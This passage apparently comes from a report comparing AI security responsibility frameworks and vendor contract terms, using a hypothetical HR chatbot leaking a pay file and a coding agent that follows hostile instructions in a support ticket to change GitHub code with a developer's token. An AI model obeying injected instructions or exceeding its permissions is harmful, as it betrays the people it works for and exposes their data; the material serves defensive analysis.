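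The rule therefore makes one party accountable for each control, which leaves four accountable for the breach. This is still clearer than the table in Singapore's 2025 paper, which listed monitoring under four groups. It also suits a negligence rule, because a court can ask each party about its own precaution. But it doesn't settle who takes charge during the breach. CoSAI's appendix leaves that to the reader, offering a sample request for an AI model to design "an incident command structure". The accompanying instructions tell the model never to leave accountability ambiguous, so its answer will presumably name an accountable party even where CoSAI's own tables conflict.

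The frameworks conflict, most seriously over agents. CoSAI grades agents on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. It runs from L0, for agents that only provide information, to L5, for agents that make decisions across different areas of work, with people reviewing those decisions afterwards. At L0 and L1 a person starts every action and the buyer is accountable. At L2 and L3 a person approves the agent's plans or watches it work, and accountability for its behaviour moves to the application developer. At L4 and L5 the developer has "shared accountability" with the agent platform provider, the company that supplies the software for building and running agents. The buyer is still accountable for setting the agent's limits.

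So the rule of one accountable party fails for the agents that people watch least. This failure matters less when one company is both developer and platform provider, as is often the case with ready-made coding agents. For separate companies, CoSAI could have kept its rule by dividing the agent's behaviour into smaller parts, such as choosing tools and enforcing limits on them.

### Who answers for the text a model reads

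A model reads text from several sources at once. CoSAI's appendix assigns a responsible party to each source, depending on how much of the system the buyer runs itself.

| Text | Buyer runs the system on rented machines | Buyer builds on a managed platform | Buyer uses a finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| System prompt | Buyer | Buyer | Application developer |
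| Documents the system retrieves | Buyer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for planning, calling tools and coordinating steps | Buyer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| Safety instructions built into the model | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

Retrieved documents are the most dangerous item in the table, because indirect prompt injection arrives through them, and accountability for them is the least clear. If the buyer built the HR chatbot on a managed platform, accountability for the laptop page is "shared", but the table doesn't specify how. If the chatbot is a finished product, the application developer is accountable for the page, even though only the buyer decides who can edit the wiki.

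Splitting the row in two would solve this. The buyer could be accountable for who can write to the wiki, and the developer for what the chatbot does with text it finds there. Each activity would then have one accountable party, as CoSAI wants, and each party would control what it is accountable for.

The first row seems fair even to a buyer whose chatbot talks to the public, although the buyer can't control what strangers type. CoSAI mentions a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealership chose to put the chatbot in front of customers, and it could have limited what the chatbot was able to promise. A Canadian tribunal decided a similar case this way. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline had to pay the passenger $812.02 despite arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity.

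### What suppliers should hand over

CoSAI wants evidence for every assignment of responsibility, so buyers don't have to rely on a supplier's word. It sets a minimum for each type of supplier.

- Model providers hand over model cards (summaries of a model's origin, tests and intended use), documents on the training data, evaluations of bias, red-team results and a list of software components.
- Cloud platforms hand over a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines how a company's controls worked over a period, along with a summary of penetration tests and a commitment on how fast they respond to incidents.
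- Agent platform providers hand over documents on how agents behave and how a person can override them, plus a SOC 2 Type II report.
- Suppliers of finished products hand over whatever on these lists applies to their product.

A buyer that asked Salesloft for the equivalent in 2025 might have learned more than Zscaler did from its questionnaire, because an auditor's report is harder to embellish. But the model provider writes most of its documents itself, and CoSAI doesn't ask for an outsider to do the red teaming. None of the documents describe the product as the buyer has set it up, so a model card can't show that the HR chatbot has access to the pay file.

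The buyer also has to produce evidence, and more of it as the agent becomes more independent. At L0 and L1, it needs ordinary logs and a record of which tools the agent is allowed to use. At L2 and L3, it should test every quarter that a person can override the agent. At L4 and L5, it should test the kill switch monthly or after each deployment, and at L5 it should also attack the agent's decision limits at least quarterly. This work could easily cost a small company more than the agent does. That may be a reason to keep the agent at L2, and CoSAI's scale at least lets buyers see the cost of independence before they buy.

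CoSAI sets no consequences for a party that fails to meet its responsibilities. It states that liability, enforcement and repair are matters for law, contracts and company policy, and advises buyers to cover remedies in their contract with each supplier. This is reasonable, since an industry group can't fine anyone, but it limits what the framework can do alone. Being named in a table gives a builder little extra reason to take a precaution. The table becomes useful once a contract refers to it, because the parties have then agreed in advance who is responsible for each precaution.

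### What the other four assign

Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers: platform, application and usage. It generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task. The platform needs a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs, and the application needs another that inspects text sent to the model and exchanges with plugins and data connectors. The buyer's share of the work depends on the product. With Copilot, Microsoft secures the application and the model, while the buyer manages how staff use the product and protects the data. Under Microsoft's general cloud guidance, the buyer is responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access whatever it buys.

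Microsoft recommends starting with finished products like Copilot because they require the least expertise from the buyer. This is fair advice for a company without security specialists, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in it because it sells Copilot. The buyer also gives up control, as Copilot's customers found in 2025.

AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI when CoSAI finished its framework. It does divide security responsibilities for one service, AgentCore Runtime, which runs agents that customers build. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, Amazon secures the hardware and network, patches the operating system and runs each user's session in its own small virtual machine. Customers are responsible for almost everything inside that machine, including the agent's code, its access rights and "prompt injection prevention".

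AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* accepts that attackers can still override a model's instructions and, like OWASP, recommends enforcing limits outside the model. Both ask the customer to limit what a fooled agent can do, which is achievable. But CoSAI makes the model provider responsible for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, whereas AWS's list of duties doesn't mention the provider, so a customer who read only that list would think it had to deal with prompt injection alone.

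AWS could also make the customer's part easier. Its command-line tool for AgentCore creates permission policies that grant broad access, and AWS tells customers not to use them in production. Under the secure-by-design approach, the tool would create narrow policies and let the customer widen them.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as four components. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the instructions and guardrails around the model. The tools are the services the agent can use, and the environment is where it runs and what it can access there. Anthropic writes that a well-trained model can still be attacked through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. The paper doesn't assign responsibility for the components to anyone. Anthropic lists its own defences, such as training the model to recognise injections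 and monitoring traffic for attacks, and encourages customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they provide.

Some readers still interpret it as dividing duties. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) makes the provider responsible for the model and the buyer responsible for the other three components. Pik's company, Backslash, sells software for securing those three. This interpretation goes further than the text and fits Anthropic's own products badly, since Anthropic writes much of the harness in Claude Code, its coding agent. Buyers can adjust that harness, but they shouldn't be responsible for the parts they didn't write.

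The fifth framework is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, published on 22 June 2026. It extends the alliance's catalogue of 247 control objectives, which it divides among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. Agent 3SRM maps these assignments onto a ten-layer description of an agent and identifies the gaps. It also adds an Agent Owner, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions", and sets out how accountability passes back up the chain when one agent gives work to another.

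CoSAI's rule determines who answers for each control, but leaves open who answers for what the agent did. The alliance assigns that accountability to one party, the Agent Owner. The Owner can't delegate it, but could still hire others to do the work, and nothing in the idea prevents the Owner from recovering its losses from a careless builder. Builders might use the Owner to avoid responsibility whenever something goes wrong, so a contract would have to rule that out.

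### The hostile support ticket

The Italian news site TecnoAndroid compares the five frameworks using an example in which a developer asks a coding agent to deal with a support ticket. The agent fetches the ticket through an MCP server. The ticket contains hostile instructions, which the agent follows, changing the company's code on GitHub with the developer's own access token. On GitHub, this looks like an ordinary change by an authorised employee.

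Under Microsoft's framework, a ready-made coding agent counts as a finished product, so its supplier should have inspected the ticket before it reached the AI model, and the buyer should have controlled access. The "whoever performs the task" test is hard to apply to the change itself, because the supplier's software made it in the developer's name. TecnoAndroid reads Microsoft's matrix as leaving the customer responsible for the agent's actions, whichever type of service it buys.

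AWS's division applies if the company built the agent itself on AgentCore. Amazon's isolation would have worked, because the agent never broke out of its virtual machine and used only access that the customer had given it. The customer would therefore be responsible for the whole incident.

Under Anthropic's four components, the failure involved a model that took the ticket for an instruction, a harness that didn't stop the change, a tool that could write to the repository, and an environment that held a powerful token. The components make a good checklist for an investigation, but they don't show who should make each repair.

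Under CoSAI's framework, accountability for the same damage depends on how independently the agent was set to work. If the developer started each step, the agent was at L1 and the developer's employer is accountable. If the agent worked within guardrails while the developer watched, it was at L3 and the company that built the agent is accountable. At L4, that company shares accountability with the agent platform provider. The buyer classifies the agent, so a buyer that expects trouble has a reason to rate it as more independent than it is, while the supplier has a reason to insist that a person was in control. They would need to agree on the level before an attack, and record it whenever someone changes the agent's settings.

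Under Agent 3SRM, the Agent Owner is responsible for the change in every setting. The owner is most likely the company that deployed the agent, but it would help for the parties to name it in writing.

| Framework | Agent's identity | Agent's permissions | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Buyer, under its general duty for accounts | Buyer | Whoever performs the task, which is unclear here |
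| AWS | Buyer, with tools from AWS | Buyer | Buyer, including prompt injection |
| Anthropic | Silent | Buyer should choose carefully | Silent on who answers |
| CoSAI | Buyer accountable, cloud platform does the work | Application developer for connections, buyer for which data agents can use | Buyer, then developer, then developer and platform provider together, as independence grows |
| Agent 3SRM | Divided by control among five roles | Divided by control among five roles | Agent Owner |

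The frameworks agree most about permissions, where the buyer nearly always has some responsibility. They disagree most about behaviour, which is what the attacker changed. According to TecnoAndroid, only two of the five assign ownership of an agent's identity, and those two divide it differently. The table counts more than two because it assumes that general rules about accounts also cover agents.

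That assumption is weakest in this example, because the agent had no identity of its own. AWS wants agents to have their own identities, and according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Agents Need Accountability That Travels With Them*, Anthropic's later Zero Trust framework calls for each running copy of an agent to have a unique, revocable identifier that appears in logs. With a separate identity for the agent, the company could have given it less access than the developer and cut the agent off without locking the developer out. A separate identity with the same permissions as the developer's would not have stopped the change to the code.

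An agent that acts for a person still needs a link to that person. AWS recommends credentials that the user delegates when an agent works for a particular user, and separate ones when it works independently. Records can be misleading even when an agent has its own identity. TecnoAndroid reports that when such a Microsoft agent acts on behalf of a user, Microsoft's systems attribute risky activity to the user, and an access policy aimed at the agent doesn't cover those requests.

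### What the tools leave to the user

Each company whose product the ticket passed through also leaves some responsibility to the user. According to TecnoAndroid, the MCP specification makes the client application responsible for validation and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. By the specification's own account, the protocol can't enforce these principles. OX Security objected to this same division of responsibility in the dispute over launch commands.

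The agent software is best placed to detect the attack because it handles both the ticket and the model's response. Claude Code checks what tools return before the model reads it, and in its automatic mode a classifier blocks actions that hostile text seems to have caused. OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub have similar protections. Their interfaces and terms of use still leave responsibility with the user. Atlassian, whose products many companies use for tickets, describes connecting an MCP client to them as the customer's choice.

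GitHub accepts any change that arrives with a valid token unless the company has set a protection rule for its main branch, the official version of the code. By default, the rule doesn't apply to administrators, so an agent using an administrator's token could get around the most useful defence in the example. GitHub could apply the rule to administrators by default, much as Salesforce now requires address limits, and still let them switch on an exception when they need one.

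The other common safeguard is asking a person to approve each action, which has well-known limits. Pik cites Anthropic's figure that developers using Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests, and concludes that people don't read them. The figure alone doesn't prove this, since most requests are probably harmless. But AWS also warns that too many requests make approval a reflex and shift liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". It would require approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage, and a change to the main branch would be one.

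No single supplier sees the whole attack. The agent software receives the instruction, the MCP server receives a token, and GitHub receives requests that appear to come from a developer. TecnoAndroid cites monitoring figures from a set of organisations where 60% of Claude Code and Claude Desktop agents contacted at least two outside suppliers within a month, and 47% contacted three or more. The site recommends that buyers list every credential each agent holds with each supplier, and rehearse revoking them all. Buyers can do both before the frameworks agree, but they need to know which of their staff would revoke the credentials.

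### Who answers inside the buyer

The frameworks mostly treat the buyer as one party, but surveys suggest that many buyers haven't decided who acts for them. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. When an agent does something unintended, 28% of their organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner. Another 15% of respondents were unsure. The margin of error would be about six points even for a random sample of this size, so the three-point gap between the first two means little, but the lack of a majority is a firmer finding.

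Borrowed credentials like the coding agent's are common. In the same survey, 31% of organisations let agents work under a person's identity, 43% use shared accounts and only 36% give an agent its own (organisations could give several answers). Yet 57% of respondents had moderate or high confidence that their agents had the right amount of access. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the borrowed credentials, because a company can't easily limit an agent whose actions it can't tell apart from an employee's.

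These figures also appear in a later research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, which combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, advises caution about the note, partly because the alliance describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. Companies that sell identity software benefit from figures showing that identity is poorly managed, which is a reason to distrust the exact percentages.

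Other surveys point the same way, with their own weaknesses.

| Survey | Who answered | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana, 2025 | 2,025 office workers in the US and UK | A third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI | Staff may not know of an owner who exists; Asana sells software for managing work |
| Wharton, 2025 | Enterprises | A third had no individual role accountable for AI | Several people may share the job |
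| Fastly, 2026 | Organisations | 43% thought ownership of security incidents was clear and 43% did not | Covers all incidents, not only AI; Fastly sells security services |
| Arkose Labs, February 2026 | 300 enterprise leaders | 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent caused an incident | Measures confidence, not ability; Arkose sells fraud protection |

The first two come from ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, and Stojan reports the Arkose survey. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine gives Fastly's figures without a sample size. Fastly also found that half of the organisations that put AI first lacked clear accountability, compared with 23% of the others. Companies may be adopting AI faster than they can manage it, or they may notice gaps in accountability only once they use agents heavily.

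None of these surveys tested whether naming an owner prevents or shortens attacks. Of Fastly's respondents, 62% believe that sharing responsibility speeds up incident response, but 73% of organisations also hold their security chief ultimately accountable for a breach. A security chief often has no authority over the product team that connected the agent.

Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report says every agent must have a human who is accountable for it. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* argues in response that a name in an inventory isn't enough, and raises the question of what the organisation must give that person. In the coding example, the owner would need at least a list of the agent's tokens, the right to revoke them without asking the product team, and notice when the agent's settings change.

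## Sellers' standard terms and public buyers' clauses

CoSAI leaves liability to the contract between buyer and supplier, which the supplier usually writes. A company that wants to build on a model can accept the provider's standard terms online with a click. Those terms largely determine how much the buyer can recover after a breach, whatever duties a framework assigns to the provider.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

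Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that build on Claude, contain almost no warranties, meaning promises about the product that the buyer can sue on. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and promises only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing won't break its own corporate rules. If it is liable, it pays at most what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits. Both limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent.

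The confidentiality clause contains the promise most relevant to security: Anthropic must take at least reasonable care to protect whatever customers send to Claude. This probably wouldn't help the company whose pay file leaked, because the file left through the chatbot's email tool, not through Anthropic's systems.

OpenAI promises a little more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it warrants that its services will broadly work as documented, and it commits to a separate list of security measures. If it breaks the security commitment, the customer can also claim indirect losses, but the total still can't exceed 12 months' payments. A new version replaced this one on 1 January 2026, according to Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents should owe their users. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the same cap in *OpenAI Business Terms*, its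 summary of the newer agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty about the product | None | It will broadly match its documentation |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, but no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, unless OpenAI breaks its security or confidentiality commitments or is grossly negligent |
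| Lawsuits the seller covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Lawsuits the buyer covers | Those about its data or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Those about its data, its own applications or use that breaks the agreement |
| Trial products | At most $1,000, or 12 months' fees if lower | No liability |

The figure for trial products comes from Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. OpenAI's agreement states that the company's trial products haven't gone through the same security measures and audits as its other products, which is a good reason to keep salary data out of them.

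Google and Microsoft follow much the same pattern. Google's terms for the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use its models, limit its liability to what the customer paid for the API over 12 months or, if Google prefers, to supplying the service again, as quoted by ConductAtlas. Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that Microsoft holds users responsible for how they use Copilot's outputs and doesn't guarantee that the outputs are accurate or suitable for making decisions.

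Anthropic's main terms require customers to tell Anthropic promptly if they believe someone has compromised their account. The terms contain no matching duty for Anthropic, though a separate addendum covers personal data. Such addenda may also give a buyer some say over the seller's suppliers. The February 2024 version of OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) let customers object to a new subprocessor, a company that OpenAI hires to handle their data. If OpenAI couldn't accommodate the objection, the customer's only remedy was to leave and get its unused prepayments back. OpenAI also accepted liability for its subprocessors' failures as if they were its own, up to the liability cap.

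### Lawsuits from outsiders

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a named cause. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend customers who are sued for infringing intellectual property, such as copyright, and to pay what a court awards. Neither extends this promise to people whose data leaked.

The buyer's promise to the seller is wider. Suppose the HR chatbot runs on Claude and employees whose pay details leaked sue Anthropic. The customer must defend Anthropic against claims related to data the customer supplied, such as the pay file, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or the law. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the customer could face unlimited costs from a lawsuit against Anthropic, while its own claim against Anthropic is limited to a year's fees. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar result because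 it makes customers cover claims related to any application they build.

The same clause also requires Anthropic's customers to cover claims that result from their users breaking its usage policy. A new version of that policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and the law firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be at risk from its own users' behaviour. It advises companies to check that their terms for users prohibit whatever Anthropic prohibits.

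Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company's copyright promise doesn't cover a customer that disabled, ignored or didn't use the relevant safety features. Conditions like these would work well for security. They are close to the fifth rule in the earlier example, which kept both sides careful by making the builder pay unless the buyer skipped its precaution. A seller could likewise cover losses from data theft if the buyer had kept outgoing email behind an approval step and the agent's permissions within agreed limits. The conditions could deal with much of sellers' likely objection that they can't predict what a buyer will connect to the model, though the price would rise.

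### Responsibility for an agent's actions

A section of OpenAI's service terms covers its autonomous agents, which it calls "dots", and similar features. It makes customers responsible for what these agents do on their behalf and requires them to set limits and supervision suited to the task. ConductAtlas dates this change to the terms to 30 September 2026, when OpenAI was still notifying the organisations its own agents had interfered with. If the same standard applied to OpenAI, it would be responsible for what those agents did.

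Customers are also "solely responsible" for the actions they take through apps that connect ChatGPT to other services. OpenAI does not develop or verify third-party apps, and it tells customers not to enable an app unless they know and trust the service behind it. As with MCP servers, few buyers can find out whether a service deserves that trust.

Smaller sellers have written similar clauses, some of them harsher. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects examples from seven companies. Docker, which makes tools for running software, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, even if it was foreseeable, and requires customers to defend it against claims from outsiders. Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs, gives customers the main responsibility for reviewing its agents' actions but appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features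 and for its own gross negligence. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors changes to sellers' terms, so it picked striking examples, and seven companies are too few to establish how common such clauses are. Splunk's terms are much fairer than Docker's because they leave the seller liable for faults only the seller can fix.

Meta's revised Commercial Terms for 2026 would have made businesses "solely responsible for" its AI features and the resulting content, and required them to "assume any and all risks associated with" both, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026). The clause would have covered changes made by features that Meta switches on automatically, though a Meta spokesperson said that advertisers could opt out of individual features.

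Meta paused the new terms on 5 November, before the clause took effect, and the March 2024 version still applied as of 10 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). Meta's current advertising terms make advertisers "solely responsible" for judging whether AI-generated content is correct and fit to publish, but only when they use or post it. This is reasonable, since advertisers can check the content before they post it. Under the paused clause, their responsibility would no longer have depended on their decision to use or post the content.

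Meta's terms for its Business Agents, which answer customers' questions on WhatsApp, weren't among the four documents it paused. They require a business to cover Meta's losses and legal fees for claims arising from the business's use of the agent. National Law Review explains that if an agent misstates a refund policy, the business may face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence.

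### How common these terms are

In March 2025 the contract-analysis company TermScout and Stanford's legal technology centre, CodeX, reported that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% of contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was therefore better for buyers than most, at least on these points.

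Consumer terms matter to companies too, because employees use personal accounts at work. Loyal Agents reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026. All four shifted risk to the user without expressly accepting any duty of loyalty, and paying for a subscription made no real difference. Google capped its liability at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever was higher. If an employee pastes a customer list into a personal account, the company can claim a few hundred dollars at best, and may have no claim at all.

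Lawyers mostly agree on where these clauses come from. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer at the contract software company Agiloft, told Barry that they follow the usual contract for online software, which assumes that a person decides what to do with the output. Mark Khater, who heads a strategy centre at Cambridge, argues that agents break this assumption because nobody reviews each step before it happens. That is true of many agents, but the buyer still chooses what an agent can open and where it can send things. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent stays within sensible permissions and does damage because the model followed a stranger's instructions. A clause that makes the buyer responsible for all of the agent's actions treats this damage the same as damage caused by the buyer's poor choice of permissions.

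### A year's fees against a payroll theft

Suppose a company pays $20 a month for each of its 400 employees to use the HR chatbot, or $96,000 a year. The pay file leaks. Investigators, lawyers, notices to staff, credit monitoring and a settlement cost the company $2.4 million, which is 25 years of fees.

| Contract | Most that the seller pays | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees, theft after a full year | $96,000 | 4% |
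| The same cap, theft after three months | $24,000 | 1% |
| Anthropic's cap for trial products | $1,000 | 0.04% |
| A higher cap of five times the annual fees | $480,000 | 20% |

The second row reflects Anthropic's wording, which counts fees the customer has already paid, so the cap is lowest when the buyer is new and least likely to have found its own mistakes. The cap is also lower further up the supply chain. If the application developer pays its model provider $10,000 a year for this chatbot, it can recover at most $10,000 from the provider, even if the model was at fault and the developer has paid the buyer $96,000. These are all maximum amounts, and a buyer whose contract contains no security warranty may be unable to prove a breach of contract and would then recover nothing.

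The cap weakens the seller's reason to be careful, as in the earlier single-buyer example, but less so when the seller has many customers. Say a precaution would cost the seller $30,000 and cut the chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. It would save the buyer $120,000 on average, so it is worth taking. With the cap, it saves the seller only 5% of $96,000, or $4,800. But if the same engineering protects seven such customers, the seller saves $33,600 and should go ahead. Capped sellers therefore still have a reason to fix a weakness in the product itself, but little reason to do anything for one customer alone, such as checking whether its pay file sits in the same folder as the laptop guide.

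There is a decent argument for capping the seller's liability. If one flaw exposed 1,000 customers like this one, they would lose $2.4 billion, while the seller's annual revenue from them would be $96 million. Few companies could pay for those losses, and a promise from a bankrupt company is worth very little. A seller offering unlimited cover would also have to charge far more than $20 a month. The sensible compromise is a separate, higher cap for security failures, which is a familiar request in contracts for ordinary software. With a cap of five times the annual fees, the seller could owe up to $480 million. That would still ruin some sellers, so the right multiple depends on how many customers one flaw could reach.

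### Customers who never signed

A contract between a seller and a buyer can't limit what the buyer owes its own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, the airline's chatbot had told a passenger to buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after purchase, and the airline refused the refund.

The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of its website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the information accurate. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that the airline was liable even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because a passenger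 has no way of knowing which part of an airline's website to believe.

The Air Canada case concerned a chatbot error that no attacker caused. Its reasoning should also apply when an attacker causes the wrong answer, as long as the company could have taken more care. Companies can also be bound by agreements their AI agents make. Dickinson Wright points to a law in nearly every US state under which a contract can bind a business even if a program made it and no person reviewed it.

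A company in Air Canada's position could try to recover the money from the chatbot's supplier. The sum was only about $800, so even a liability cap of one year's fees would probably have covered it. Such a cap wouldn't cover a large leak of personal data, and the company would have to bear the rest because its own liability to customers would have no cap.

### Contracts that buyers write

OpenAI asks for much more when it is the customer. Under its *Supplier Security Measures*, a supplier that causes an incident by breaking the measures must pay for legally required notices, call-centre support and credit monitoring for the people affected. These payments cover some of the main costs in the payroll example, so the list is a good starting point for any buyer. OpenAI alone controls the timing and content of the notices, but even OpenAI accepts that the liability cap in the main contract applies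 to the supplier's payments.

Public bodies in the European Union can start from model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025. A full set covers high-risk systems and a lighter one covers the rest, and both are voluntary. The full set requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records and technical documentation, and correct a system that no longer meets the clauses. It also gives the public body a right to audit. The supplier must design the system to be secure from the start, with a level of cybersecurity that suits its intended use, and the parties list the specific measures in an annex.

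What the buyer writes in that annex matters more than the clause. A town gains very little by writing "industry-standard protection", but if it requires a person to approve every outgoing email, it can check whether the seller complies. The model clauses also leave liability to the rest of the contract, so a public buyer could sign all of them and still be able to recover at most a year's fees for a breach of any clause.

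The US General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that the rest of the federal government buys from, published a more forceful draft clause on the basic safeguarding of AI systems in March 2026. It would have required contractors to report security incidents, keep government data out of model training, and take responsibility for the company that supplies the underlying model. It would also have allowed the government to use the system for any lawful purpose and taken precedence over the seller's commercial terms.

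The duty to answer for the model provider is the hardest for a contractor to meet. A small firm that sells agencies a document-search tool built on Claude or GPT buys the model on the standard terms described above, and the provider has little reason to rewrite them for one reseller. The firm would owe the government duties that it couldn't pass on to the provider. But if the clause left the provider out, the government would have nobody accountable for a large part of the system. The agency would do better to get the commitments directly from the few companies that make the models and let every contractor rely on them.

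Permission for any lawful use goes beyond security, and at least one seller has refused something similar. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude for defence operations. Anthropic wouldn't allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons, according to TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*. The partnership ended, and the Pentagon turned to more accommodating suppliers, including OpenAI.

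### When a buyer can change the terms

The Pentagon couldn't change Anthropic's terms, but it could leave, and another seller was ready to replace Anthropic. A buyer's power depends mostly on whether it has such an alternative and whether losing its business would hurt the seller. Khater thinks large financial institutions could demand better terms and that most aren't trying. Khater wants them to ask for a warranty of accuracy for the specific use, some compensation for losses from serious errors, and disclosure of known problems, including new ones as they emerge. Disclosure would help most with security, because a buyer that knows about a weakness can restrict the agent until the seller fixes it.

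Publicity can also change sellers' terms, sometimes faster than negotiation. In November 2026, lawyers told the trade publication Digiday that OpenAI's terms for its new ChatGPT Business Hub might make businesses give up legal claims unrelated to the product. OpenAI revised the terms within hours of Digiday's first questions, according to *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, and said it hadn't intended the earlier wording to cover such claims.

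Meta paused its terms under much heavier pressure. Publishers had complained, an Oslo court had temporarily banned Meta from enforcing the terms, and the UK's competition regulator had opened an investigation (Search Engine Journal's *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* (2026)). Senator Adam Schiff also wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, according to Engadget's *Meta weighs delaying 'alarming' new business terms as backlash grows* (2026). Nearly all of this pressure was about a different clause, which would have let Meta's software crawl its business customers' websites. Meta paused the clause on AI errors along with it, so small advertisers benefited from the lawyers and political support of news publishers. Meta hasn't withdrawn the terms, so the clause could return.

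A small buyer can rarely negotiate at all. LegalVision's *AI Service Agreements*, written for Australian businesses, warns that most AI providers offer standard terms that customers can't change, and recommends reading them before committing and keeping personal information out of public AI tools. It can do a few other things that cost little:

- It can compare sellers on their terms as well as their prices, starting with the cap and the clause on agents.
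- It can ask for the security audit report. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave customers the latest one once a year if they asked in writing.
- It can leave the seller's safety features on, since switching them off may cancel an indemnity.
- It can give someone the job of reading notices from the seller. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer had only five business days to leave after a change that materially weakened security.
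- It can limit what it has to lose. If a leak would cost $2.4 million and the contract would return $96,000, the cheapest protection is to keep the pay file where the chatbot can't open it.

The last of these helps most, and it needs no one's agreement.

### Clauses that a buyer can test

Many negotiated contracts set the standard of care in general words. In Britain, suppliers often replace the duty of reasonable care that the law implies with a promise to follow "good industry practice", according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*. This describes how a careful company works and doesn't promise any result. *Spotlight On Agentic AI* suggests that for agents it might include testing before release, starting with narrow tasks and tight restrictions, logging incidents and documenting known limits, but concedes that the field has no broadly accepted norms yet. A vague standard rises as practice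 improves, but after a breach the two sides would need experts to argue about what it meant at the time.

Some existing commitments are much more exact. In the 2024 version of its security measures, OpenAI (2024) promises to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for logins to its identity provider, and to give each user a unique login. An auditor can check either promise in an afternoon, and after a breach there would be little dispute about whether OpenAI had kept it. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer who proved that OpenAI had broken one of these promises could also claim indirect losses. But both promises protect OpenAI's own systems, and neither affects whether a model obeys a hidden instruction.

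A clause can be precise and easy to test but still be a bad one. The US bank JPMorgan Chase requires AI agents that use its website to answer truthfully whenever anyone asks whether they are human. PromptArmor objects that no language model can be certain to comply every time, and the customer who sent the agent is responsible for its errors. A buyer would make the same mistake by asking a supplier to promise that its model will never follow an injected instruction. A promise about the software around the model is more realistic because ordinary code can enforce it. For the HR chatbot, a buyer might ask for clauses like these.

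| General promise | Version that a buyer can test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate safeguards on email | The chatbot sends nothing outside the company until a named employee approves it | Hide an instruction in a wiki page and see whether anything leaves |
| Prompt notice of incidents | The supplier reports suspected access to the buyer's data within 72 hours | Compare the dates in the supplier's incident report |
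| Notice of significant changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it replaces the model | Check the model version in the logs |
| Deletion of access when the contract ends | The supplier deletes its copies of every token within 24 hours and confirms it in writing | Look for any later use of the tokens, then revoke them anyway |

Each clause addresses a failure in an earlier case. Salesloft's first notices missed the customers who had connected Drift to their email, and Zscaler's token still worked weeks after Zscaler had stopped using the product. The deadlines are suggestions. A supplier might reasonably want more time to replace a model that has a security flaw than to add a feature, or no waiting period if the old model is dangerous.

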